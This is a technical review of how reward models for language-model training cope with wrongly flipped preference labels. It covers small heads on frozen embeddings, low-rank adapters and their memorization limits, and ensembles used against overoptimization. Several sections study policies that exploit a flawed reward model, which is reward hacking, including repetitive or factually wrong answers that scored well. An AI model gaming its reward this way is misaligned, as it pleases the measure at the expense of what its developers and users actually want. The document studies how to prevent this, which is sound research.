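Reward models that use the same embeddings can respond differently to label errors. Sun, Shen and Ton trained Bradley-Terry networks and classifiers on 40,000 comparisons, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The Bradley-Terry networks did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less performance as the error rate rose. In another test, with β fixed at 1, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning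 Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also recommends classifiers for noisy or ambiguous annotations.

The classifier probably beats the Bradley-Terry model at high error rates because its estimates vary less from one sample of labels to another. The gap can't come from Bradley-Terry using the wrong formula, because that model describes the simulated labels exactly. Lower variance would also explain why the classifier's advantage disappears when the labels are clean.

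Sun, Shen and Ton also compared responses to different prompts. These tend to differ more in quality than two random responses to the same prompt, which are often about equally good. The simulated annotator therefore made fewer mistakes, and the resulting reward models chose better responses. The benefit was greatest when they deliberately used responses of similar quality, taking the two middle-ranked responses out of ten for each prompt. But the simulated annotator already had a score for every response. A person might find it much harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a good legal summary, which could cancel the gain.

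Their paper includes a proof that a Bradley-Terry network on fixed embeddings will eventually learn the true reward, up to an added constant. The proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor, the bound on the error shrinks as

n^(−(1+α)s / ((1+α)s + d))

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding, s measures the smoothness of the reward, and α describes how rarely the preferences are nearly certain. With d = 2,048, s = 2 and α = 0, a thousand times as many comparisons would reduce this expression by less than 1%. The good results with a few thousand labels must therefore depend on something the theorem leaves out, most likely that the embeddings make the useful distinctions easy to learn.

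### Averages of ten small models

Sun and colleagues used the same set-up to repeat earlier ensemble work by Coste and others. They trained ten heads, averaged their scores, and compared the average with a single head's score. The experiment covered two kinds of head, two datasets, three language models that generated the text, four error rates and five dataset sizes. With ten heads per ensemble and five repetitions, they trained 12,000 heads in total, which took 22 hours on one machine without a graphics processor.

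Averaging clearly improved the choice of responses. The improvement shrank as the labels became cleaner, particularly at error rates below 5%, and was generally larger for LightGBM than for the neural network. We would expect both results if averaging mainly cancels random errors specific to individual training runs, because cleaner labels lead to fewer such errors and decision trees are known to change a lot when their training data change slightly.

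Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to "conservative modeling approaches". This is a strange description of a plain average, which raises a single member's underestimate just as much as it lowers a single member's overestimate. Reduced variance is a simpler explanation of the results.

Extra training data may be another reason for LightGBM's larger gain. LightGBM ran with its default settings, under which it produces the same trees every time it trains on the same data, so the ten members must have differed in their training comparisons or labels. If each member had its own set, the ensemble as a whole learned from more labels than the single model it was compared with.

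All ten heads use the same embeddings. If two responses have nearly identical embeddings even though one contains a serious mistake, every head will tend to give them similar scores, so their average scores will tend to be similar too.

### Why a head can tolerate flipped labels

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, by Shawn Im and Sharon Li, studies preference labels flipped uniformly at random and helps explain why a head that could memorize wrong labels often doesn't. In their model, the training examples form two clusters of embeddings, one positive and one negative, each with its own correct answer. Training adjusts only the last layer and stops after a limited number of steps.

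At the start of training, every example has equal influence, so the first step moves the weights along the difference between the average embedding of the examples labelled positive and that of the examples labelled negative. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels at random multiplies the length of this difference by 1 − 2ε on average, but doesn't change its average direction. The errors change the direction only by chance, and this effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of examples N grows. Later steps give more influence to examples the model gets wrong, including mislabelled ones, so the result depends on stopping early.

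Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions, the share of new examples the model gets wrong stays exponentially small as long as

ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

where γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed and C depends on how far apart the clusters are. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). The factor of (1 − 2ε)² is the one that also governs the information in a noisy label on a close pair. At ε = 0.4, it makes the required number 25 times as large. As ε approaches one half, the error rises in a nearly straight line towards 50%.

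The theorem is useful for these relationships but not as a numerical guarantee. Its formal conditions require cos φ to be below 0.2 and tan φ to be at most √log N, where 2φ is the angle between the centres of the two clusters. Both can hold only when log N exceeds 24, which means more than 26 billion examples.

The experiments show the same pattern with far less data. Im and Li trained a linear model on artificial 512-dimensional embeddings, using between 200 and 2,000 examples and averaging over 100 runs. Accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate when the clusters were tighter or there were more examples. They then flipped labels in an Anthropic dataset of statements that express or reject a particular attitude, and trained Llama models to recognize the attitude. This training updated all the weights, so the results show that the pattern extends beyond frozen backbones but don't measure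 the benefit of freezing one.

The Llama tests also show how much separation depends on the backbone. The table gives the distance between the average embeddings of the positive and negative statements for two attitudes. (An acausal trade is a bargain between agents that can't communicate.)

| Model | Desire to remove safety precautions | Willingness to make acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
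| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Of the three models, all given the same statements and labels, the instruction-tuned one had the widest separation and was the most robust to flipped labels. The smallest model was the least robust. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training and using a method designed for noisy labels if it is small.

### What a frozen embedding leaves out

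A head can only use distinctions that the embedding contains. If two responses have exactly the same embedding, they get the same score, no matter how many annotators prefer one of them. Embeddings of different texts are rarely identical, but the relevant difference can be so faint that a head needs a huge number of labels to find it. Fine-tuning the backbone can enlarge this difference, but it also allows wrong labels to change the features.

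The k/(2n) formula for sampling error gives a rough idea of when fine-tuning becomes worthwhile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frozen embedding lacks enough information to add 0.05 to the log loss, and that fine-tuning avoids this added loss but has the sampling error of 400 additional weights. The two methods do equally well when 400/(2n) = 0.05, or at 4,000 clean comparisons. If most pairs are close, that number rises to 25,000 when 30% of the labels are randomly flipped and to 100,000 when 40% are. With 10,000 comparisons, a frozen backbone would then be better if the labels were this noisy, and fine-tuning would be better if they were clean, much as Sun and colleagues found on the Helpful data.

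Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for new embeddings designed for judging text, because language models learn embeddings for generating it. They also concede that cheaper computing may eventually remove the main reason for not fine-tuning the whole network.

A better backbone can recover some of the lost information without any change to the head. Pan and colleagues trained a small network on frozen embeddings from several language models to predict whether a response was safe, after flipping 20% of the training labels. The network's mean squared error on clean test labels was 0.090 with embeddings from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.080 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version.

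Their other results suggest that small heads remain vulnerable to flipped labels even when the backbone is frozen. Their training method, SelectiveRM, discards labels that conflict with those of similar responses. With embeddings from a Llama 3 reward model, it reduced error relative to ordinary training from 0.089 to 0.057 on the safety data and from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings.

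Some of that error doesn't harm best-of-n, however, because the flips also shrink a model's confidence, here from 100% to 80%. A model that reported 80% confidence on every response and classified 8% of them wrongly would have a mean squared error of 0.088, almost exactly what Pan and colleagues measured on the safety data. If SelectiveRM reports close to full confidence, its error of 0.057 means it gets about 6% wrong, which would be an improvement of only about two percentage points. Language models trained against the two reward models also differed modestly. With Qwen2.5-7B, SelectiveRM raised the share of safe responses by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points on three safety tests.

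Another way to protect a small head is to avoid noisy annotations. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a linear head on a frozen vision-language model. Each training pair consists of a real caption and an altered version of it, so nobody has to judge which is better. With the same number of pairs, the head learned more from these than from RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset. The head can learn only distinctions that researchers know how to create by altering a caption and that the frozen model already represents.

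## Low-rank adapters and the memorization of wrong labels

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between training a small head and fine-tuning the whole network. It changes the backbone, so it can bring out distinctions that a frozen embedding barely represents, but each change has few free parameters. Some researchers claim that this restriction makes LoRA resistant to wrong labels. Nearly all their evidence comes from text and image classification, and very little from reward models.

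### How LoRA works

A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is usually a small number such as 8. B typically starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter has 65,536. Because adapters are small, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) uses them to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need.

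### A limit on memorization

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, offers three theoretical results to explain the claimed resistance. The first is a limit on how many arbitrary labels an adapter can fit. A matrix of rank r has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, slightly fewer than the r(d + k) numbers in B and A, because different pairs of B and A can have the same product. Each example to be fit imposes at least one constraint, so once the examples outnumber the degrees of freedom, some sets of labels cannot be fit exactly.

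The proof assumes a single adapted matrix and inputs in general position, meaning that they have no coincidental alignments. It shows only that the adapter can't fit some sets of labels, which is a weak guarantee. For example, a linear model with 14 weights can't fit every possible labelling of 20 comparisons, but it can fit a random one 97% of the time.

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out the exact probability that a linear model can separate randomly labelled points. A model can separate about twice as many points as it has weights, and at exactly twice as many the probability is one half. This limit is 28 comparisons for Go's 14 weights and 4,096 for a linear head on a 2,048-number embedding. Beyond the limit, the larger model's chance of fitting random labels falls sharply, to about one in a thousand at 4,300 comparisons.

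The table compares these limits with those for LoRA. The last two rows add up the limits for all 128 matrices in a hypothetical model with 32 layers and four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices per layer.

| Trained part | Approximate limit on randomly labelled comparisons |
|---|---|
| 14 weights | 28 |
| Linear head with 2,048 weights | 4,096 |
| Rank-8 adapter on one matrix | 65,472 |
| Rank-1 adapters on 128 matrices | 1.05 million |
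| Rank-8 adapters on 128 matrices | 8.4 million |

Go and colleagues trained on 10,000 comparisons, more than 350 times the limit for their 14 weights. This is also more than twice the limit for the linear head, but far below the limit for a rank-8 adapter on even one matrix. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training comparisons, and rank-1 adapters throughout the larger model would still have more than six degrees of freedom per comparison. So reward models are seldom trained on enough comparisons to exceed Steele's limit. A model trained on fewer may not memorize its wrong labels, but the theorem is no reason to expect that.

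Steele tested adapters on DistilBERT, a compact text-encoding network small enough for the limit to matter. He trained them to sort AG News articles into four topics, with up to 60% of the labels wrong. After 50 epochs, or passes through the data, adapters of rank 2 and 4 had not fitted all the wrong labels, while those of rank 32 and 64 could come close to fitting every label even when 40% were wrong. Steele adapted two 768 by 768 matrices in each of DistilBERT's six layers, which gives a combined limit of about 74,000 examples at rank 4 and 578,000 at rank 32. AG News has 120,000 training articles, so the results are in line with the theorem, though the low-rank adapters may simply have learned more slowly.

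### The best rank for noisy labels

Steele's second result concerns the choice of rank. A higher rank lets the adapter represent the correct pattern more closely but increases the error from limited data and wrong labels. With n examples and a flip rate of ε, Steele writes the expected error as the sum of three terms, each up to a constant:

error ≈ r^(−2α) + rd/n + εrd/n

The first term is the part of the pattern that a rank-r adapter misses, and α describes how quickly it shrinks as the rank grows. The second is ordinary sampling error, and the third is the extra error from fitting wrong labels. The sum is smallest when r is proportional to

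(n / (d(1 + ε)))^(1/(2α + 1))

The derivation assumes squared loss, so it indicates only the general trend for the log loss used in classification and reward modelling. It also assumes that the first term shrinks as a power of r. Steele considers values of α between 1 and 2 typical.

The best rank falls only slightly as noise rises. With α = 1, a 25% rate of wrong labels would lower it from 16 to 15. At ε = 0.5 the formula still gives 14, although a binary label with a 50% chance of being wrong carries no information. For preference labels, it seems better to use the result from the section on Go's model that a label on a close pair keeps only (1 − 2ε)² of its information. Multiplying n by this factor instead of using Steele's correction lowers the best rank from 16 to about 10 at ε = 0.25 and to between 5 and 6 at ε = 0.4.

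Steele tried six ranks on AG News with 30% of the labels wrong and found that a rank of about 8 was best. He doesn't give the best rank at other noise levels, so it is unclear whether the best rank falls as noise rises.

Rank can matter even when the number of examples is far below the memorization limit. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes adapters trained on 750 triplets, each made up of a text, a second text that matches it in preference, and a distractor that resembles it in meaning. Average test accuracy over eleven datasets rose from 67.6% at rank 4 to 68.7% at rank 16, then fell to 63.8% at rank 64. No labels had been flipped, and the 46 training steps amounted to about one pass through the data, so the adapters had little opportunity to memorize individual triplets. The paper attributes the drop to the larger adapters beginning to overwrite useful pretrained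 features. The scaling rule may have contributed, because it multiplied BA by 3 at every rank, and a product with more terms can change the model further in the same number of steps. The results come from one run per rank.

### Learning clean patterns first

Third, Steele argues that correctly labelled examples dominate early training because they share a pattern, and that wrong labels dominate only later. Im and Li made a similar argument for small heads.

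Steele puts the transition at a time proportional to

log(1/ε) / (γσ)

where γ is the learning rate and σ measures the weakest part of the clean pattern that the adapter can learn. Most progress before half this time comes from clean examples, and most progress after twice this time comes from memorizing wrong ones. Memorization would start 2.5 times sooner with 40% of labels wrong than with 10%. The proof assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values, that the network behaves almost linearly there, and that the strengths of the different parts of the clean pattern are well separated.

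Steele concludes that a lower rank delays memorization, and he reports that larger ranks memorized sooner in his experiments. But his formula implies the opposite, because raising the rank adds weaker parts of the pattern, which lowers σ and moves the transition later. A lower rank may well delay memorization, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

The order of learning isn't unique to LoRA either. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) credits its discovery to a 2017 paper by Devansh Arpit and others, which found that deep networks generally fit clean examples before noisy ones. Steele cites 2020 work by Sheng Liu and others on stopping training early to prevent memorization. If full fine-tuning follows the same order, much of LoRA's apparent advantage could disappear when training is stopped at the right time for both methods.

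### LoRA and full fine-tuning with wrong labels

Steele did not fully fine-tune a model for comparison. He cites *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) for the observation that LoRA is more robust to label noise, but that paper compares how much a model forgets under LoRA and full fine-tuning when it learns programming or mathematics. In one programming experiment, a model scored 0.509 on a measure of retained abilities after LoRA training at rank 64 and 0.414 after full fine-tuning.

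Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) made a direct comparison with wrong labels in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*. They fine-tuned BERT, an older text-encoding network, on two classification tasks. The SST-5 task is to rate the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale, and the BANKING77 task is to identify which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. The table gives the best test accuracy at any point in training and the average over the last few epochs.

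| Task and wrong labels | Full, best | Full, end | LoRA, best | LoRA, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 20% random | 51.3% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 49.5% |
| SST-5, 40% random | 50.6% | 42.9% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| SST-5, 60% random | 47.9% | 35.5% | 48.2% | 46.1% |
| BANKING77, 60% random | 78.2% | 58.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| SST-5, 60% dependent on the text | 44.8% | 38.9% | 44.2% | 39.8% |

On SST-5 with 60% random errors, LoRA's final accuracy was more than ten points higher than full fine-tuning's, but their best accuracies were almost equal. Most of LoRA's advantage there came from losing less accuracy when training continued too long. Early stopping could give full fine-tuning similar protection if developers had enough reliable labels to know when to stop. (The best accuracies are slightly inflated because picking them requires the test labels.) On BANKING77, LoRA led by 3.7 points even when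 both methods were at their best, so training too long doesn't explain all of its advantage.

In the last row, where the errors depended on the text, LoRA's lead at the end of training shrank to 0.9 points. These errors follow a pattern of their own, which a low-rank adapter can learn early along with the correct one.

The rows with 60% errors also need care when applied to preferences. With five categories and random errors, the correct label is still the most common for each kind of sentence, at 40% against 15% for each of the others. Preference labels have only two possible values, so flipping 60% of them would train a reward model to score the worse response higher.

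Kim and colleagues found that adapters, with their limited capacity, were slow to memorize wrong labels, but that wrong labels also interfered more with their learning of the correct ones. Their remedy, CleaR, uses an example's loss to estimate the probability that its label is correct. It then routes the example through the adapter at random, separately in each layer, with a higher probability if the label looks correct. On SST-5 with 60% random label errors, CleaR raised LoRA's accuracy at the end of training from 46.1% to 48.9%.

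Kim and colleagues tested whether this selection was responsible for the gain, using a different type of adapter and turning off CleaR's usual consistency penalty. Selection by estimated correctness gave 48.6% at the end of training, compared with 40.5% for random selection and 34.3% for favouring labels that looked wrong. For preference data, though, a high loss could just as well mean that the annotator had an unusual but genuine taste.

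### Adapters that detect wrong labels

Steele and Yuan both use memorization to find errors. Steele's method, RACT, trains a rank-4 adapter and a rank-16 adapter on the same data. If the larger adapter fits a label much better than the smaller one, RACT flags that label as probably wrong. On AG News with 30% of labels wrong, 91.1% of the flags were correct, and RACT found 91.1% of the errors. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, both figures were just under 80%.

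Steele's memorization limit can't easily explain this success. His argument works only if the number of wrong labels is well above the smaller adapter's limit and well below the larger one's. If he trained on all of AG News, about 36,000 labels were wrong. The two adapters' limits are both below that number when calculated for a single matrix (6,128 and 24,320) and both above it when calculated for all twelve (about 74,000 and 292,000). RACT more likely works because the larger adapter memorizes faster.

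Finding the label errors did not improve the classifier on text. All the methods in this table used training data with 30% of the labels wrong.

| Method | AG News | IMDB | CIFAR-10 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.53% | 88.01% | 46.71% |
| Label smoothing, which softens every label | 91.66% | 87.97% | 46.51% |
| RACT | 91.46% | 86.47% | 47.36% |

Ordinary training did slightly better than RACT on both text datasets, although Steele ran it there only once. Even when 30% of labels are randomly wrong, the correct category is still the most common. DistilBERT's pretrained features probably separate news topics well, so an adapter has little to learn before it classifies most articles correctly.

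DeLoRA, a method from Yuan and colleagues, uses two adapters of the same kind but controls when each can learn. Early in training, a penalty limits changes to the "noisy" adapter while the "clean" adapter learns freely. The penalty gradually shifts to the clean adapter, so the noisy adapter should memorize most of the wrong labels. DeLoRA keeps a label if the clean adapter fits it better than the noisy one does. It has GPT-4o relabel the rest, then trains a new classifier on the corrected data.

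The baseline in these experiments is the strongest evidence against the view that LoRA resists noise by itself. Yuan and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA adapters on Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to classify sentences in SST-2 as positive or negative. Accuracy fell from 97.0% with clean labels to 86.4% with 20% of labels flipped and 64.6% with 40% flipped. A model that copied the label of the most similar training sentence would be right at most 80% and 60% of the time at these flip rates, which is not much worse than the adapters. The adapters had 13.7 million parameters, and SST-2 has fewer than 70,000 training examples, so the memorization limit did not apply and the adapters probably memorized many of the wrong labels. Like preference data, SST-2 has only two possible labels.

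With 40% of labels flipped, DeLoRA raised accuracy to 95.8%, while CleaR reached 66.8% in the same comparison. Part of DeLoRA's gain came from GPT-4o, which supplied labels for training the detector as well as the later corrections. GPT-4o classified the SST-2 test sentences with 91.5% accuracy without task-specific training. On Trec, a dataset of questions sorted by type, DeLoRA improved accuracy from 90.2% to 97.6% with 40% of labels wrong. When Yuan and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that used GPT-4o's labels for the detector, accuracy fell to 92.0%.

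### Few epochs and softer labels in reward models

Steele, Kim and Yuan all experimented on classification. Researchers noticed the danger of training reward models too long well before anyone proposed LoRA as a defence. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for only one epoch because further epochs quickly worsened its loss on held-out comparisons, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. A model that sees each comparison once has less chance to memorize its label, however many parameters it has.

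Zhu and colleagues also saw reward models get worse after the first epoch. Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, gradually moves each label towards the model's own prediction. Write a label as y = 1 if the annotator preferred A and y = 0 if the annotator preferred B. After each round of training, the new label is

(1 − β)y + βσ(r(A) − r(B))

where β is a small step size. If y = 1, the model gives A a 60% chance of winning, and β = 0.1, the label becomes 0.96.

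Smoothing works because the model learns a rare comparison slowly, so the label softens before the reward gap can grow large. A comparison that occurs a thousand times changes the gap before its labels soften much. A wrong label that contradicts a widespread pattern should also fade, because the model will keep predicting the opposite. But if most annotators share a mistake, the model will learn it early, and smoothing will then push dissenting labels towards that mistake.

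Training for a single epoch may prevent most memorization of randomly flipped labels, even without LoRA. *Aligning to Illusions* describes reward models trained for one epoch on all of HH-RLHF and does not mention adapters. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. As flips increased, the model became less confident overall and did not make more confident mistakes. We would expect roughly this from a model that learns the observed preference rates instead of memorizing individual labels. Still, the model trained with 10% flips ranked about 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, although random variation between runs may account for some of this.

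The adapter's rank seems to matter little on ordinary preference data. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from PaLM 2 S, a Google language model, both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at four ranks.

| Training method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness (SHP) | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 77.2% |
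| LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 77.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0% | 81.3% | 77.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% |

The LoRA models trained less than 0.1% of the parameters, but their accuracy on held-out labels came close to that of full fine-tuning and sometimes beat it. Rank 4 did better than rank 16 on all three datasets, but rank 1 did not, and Sidahmed and colleagues don't consider the differences between ranks significant. With the smallest version of PaLM 2, LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on these tasks, perhaps because a weaker base model needs larger changes.

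The training labels surely included some wrong ones, so if low rank strongly protected against memorizing them, we might expect rank 1 to do noticeably better than higher ranks. But the test labels contain the same kinds of errors, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect. Sidahmed and colleagues did not deliberately flip any labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* included flipped preference labels, but its LoRA reward models all used rank 32.

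No published experiment appears to have varied both adapter rank and flip rate in a reward model. Such an experiment would also need to vary the number of epochs, since Kim's results suggest that low rank helps mainly when training goes on too long. If a fully fine-tuned reward model did as well after one epoch as a low-rank one did after several, developers could get the same protection by stopping early.

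## Five reward models trained on labels with 25% flipped

Early stopping and small adapters are meant to keep a single reward model from memorizing wrong labels. Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips. They trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, then rescaled and averaged the predicted rewards. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people can make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. Half of these random answers would be right by chance, so this is equivalent to assuming that 5% of labels are flipped.

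Building this assumption into the loss limits the influence of any one label. If the model scores the chosen clip 6 points below the other, the gradient that narrows this gap has size 0.998 under the ordinary log loss but only 0.04 under Christiano's version, which treats the label as a probable mistake. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that the same adjustment brought no benefit in a later test on 1,812 human preferences. The models in that test had only a few parameters, so they probably weren't overfitting without it.

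### Training the five models

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's overoptimization experiment, adding ensembles and wrong labels. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled each pair. To make a noisy version of the dataset, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, or 11,500.

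The reward models came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Most experiments used the 44-million-parameter models. An ensemble normally had five members, each trained for five epochs on all 46,000 comparisons. The members differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the training examples.

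With Christiano's resampling, each member would have trained without about 37% of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues avoided it because models trained on less data tend to perform worse. All five members therefore trained on the same 11,500 wrong labels, and combining their scores can't remove the errors they all learned from those labels.

### Three ways to combine five scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean of the five scores. A more conservative rule takes the minimum, so a response scores well only if every member rates it highly. The third rule subtracts a penalty when the members disagree:

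score = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the five scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the three rules applied to two invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| B | 3.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

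The mean picks B, although four of the five members score it below A. The other two rules pick A. A search through thousands of responses is likely to turn up some like B, so a single faulty member can badly distort the selection under the mean.

The minimum overrates a response only if every member does. If each member independently overrated 10% of responses, all five would overrate one in 100,000, and a search through 12,500 responses would find one of these on about 12% of prompts. But the members share a pretrained network and a training set, so joint mistakes must be more common.

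The minimum can also rank a good response too low because of a single member's score. Suppose response C scores 1.4 with four members and 0.4 with the fifth. Its mean is 1.2 and its penalized mean is 1.12, so both of those rules rank it above A. The minimum ranks it below A, which is a mistake if the fifth member is wrong.

The effect of the variance penalty depends heavily on λ. When λ is below about 0.11, B scores higher than A, as it does under the mean. At λ = 1, B's score falls to 0.18, lower than any member's score. The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

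Taking the minimum involves no weight to tune, but it requires the members' scores to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not set. If one member's scores were all two points lower than the others', that member would nearly always supply the minimum, and the other four would have almost no influence. Rescaling each model's rewards, as Christiano did, prevents this.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

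score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β) over the members)

This approaches the mean as β grows large and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the members' scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The scores for response B are far from normally distributed. At β = 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1, the full formula gives B 0.71, while the variance penalty gives it 0.18. Most of B's variance comes from the single score of 3.0, and the variance penalty penalizes unusually high scores as much as unusually low ones, whereas the full formula mainly penalizes low scores. The full formula still ranks A higher, at 0.98, but by a smaller margin.

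### Choosing from 12,500 responses

Coste and colleagues used each rule to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses, the maximum giving a KL divergence of 8.4. With clean labels and 44-million-parameter members, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single reward models. With flipped labels, the gain was up to about 75%. The gold score still rose and then fell under the mean when labels were flipped, but it did not fall under the minimum or the variance penalty.

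These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward scale has no natural zero. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but if we add ten points to every score, the same rise is a gain of 3%. The win rates in the paper's appendix are easier to interpret. With flipped labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice above a single model's choice on 57.8% of prompts when the ensemble used the mean, 58.3% when it used the minimum and 58.2% when it used the variance penalty.

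Measured by win rate, most of the benefit came from having five models, and the conservative rules added almost nothing. This is consistent with the decline in the mean's gold score, because a win rate ignores how bad the losing responses are. A few terrible choices could lower the average score without changing the win rate much.

Some of the single reward models overoptimized and others did not, and their validation loss, measured on held-out comparisons, did not predict which would. In one set of five, the model with the highest validation loss avoided overoptimization while some models with lower losses did not. A developer could not have used validation loss to pick the safest model, which is a good practical argument for using all five.

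### Training a policy against the ensemble

The conservative rules made more of a difference when Coste and colleagues trained the policy with PPO. Without a KL penalty, both rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. With a small KL penalty of 0.01, they prevented it without noticeably lowering the final gold score. A single reward model trained on flipped labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final score. With flipped labels, the best penalty for the mean was 0.1.

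A KL penalty discourages every departure from the original policy, including improvements. The variance penalty mainly discourages responses that the reward models score differently, so the policy can move further towards responses that they all score highly.

The disagreement among members during training fits this explanation. With flipped labels, the variance among the members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimized the mean, but grew by only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The starting variance was also much higher with flipped labels than with clean ones. Since all five members had trained on the same flips, this suggests they fitted the wrong labels in somewhat different ways.

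However, disagreement is only a rough guide to error. Christiano and colleagues used it to decide which pairs of clips to show people, and this made performance worse on some tasks.

The appendix gives win rates against single reward models for other sizes of member, all trained with 25% of labels flipped.

| Size of each member | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
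|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In policy training, averaging five of the smallest models was hardly better than using one, but the variance penalty clearly improved results. Small differences between the PPO figures mean little, because the single models used for comparison had standard deviations of 3 to 4 points.

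Coste and colleagues also tested PPO with longer training and noisier labels. When they extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with a KL penalty of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their peak. In a separate experiment with 35% of the labels flipped, ensembles again performed better and reduced overoptimization.

The conservative rules prevented repetition but not factual errors in responses to one sample prompt, which asks for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained against a single reward model names the right airport but then keeps repeating that it is a major hub for a variety of airlines. The policies trained with the conservative rules avoid this repetition, but one puts the airport 43 miles away and the other puts it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is actually about 14 miles south of downtown. None of the reward models was likely to score distances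 accurately, so their agreement didn't prevent these errors.

### More members, larger members and more data

Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth member made little difference. If the members' errors were independent, going from four to five would still reduce the variance of their average by a fifth. Most of the remaining error may therefore have been common to all the members, though the differences are too small to be sure.

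Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped at every reward model size and dataset size they tried. They call the benefit "orthogonal" to that of larger models and more data, meaning that developers can combine them. A larger reward model usually requires a larger pretrained network, whereas an ensemble only requires fine-tuning the same network several times.

But the best-of-n benefit seems to depend on model size. The mean of five models won on about 58% of prompts when each model had 7 or 44 million parameters, and on 72% when each had 1.3 billion. This may be because larger models can memorize more of the wrong labels in five epochs, which would leave more errors specific to each model for averaging to cancel. If so, part of the apparent benefit of ensembles comes from correcting errors introduced in training.

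### Would shorter training have worked as well?

Training for so many epochs is the most serious weakness in the design. Ouyang's and Zhu's reward models got worse after the first epoch, yet Coste and colleagues trained theirs for five, with a quarter of the labels wrong. They don't report a comparison with a single model trained for one epoch, which would have taken much less compute than an ensemble and might have avoided some of the overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* trained its reward models for only one or two epochs.

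Other evidence suggests that random flips may do little harm. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that the accuracy of reward models was fairly robust to flipped labels on all the preference datasets it tested. On one of them, UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) from 0.183 to 0.086. The flips made an overconfident model less confident. But these tests used fixed pairs of responses, so they could easily miss the rare large errors that a search through 12,500 responses would find.

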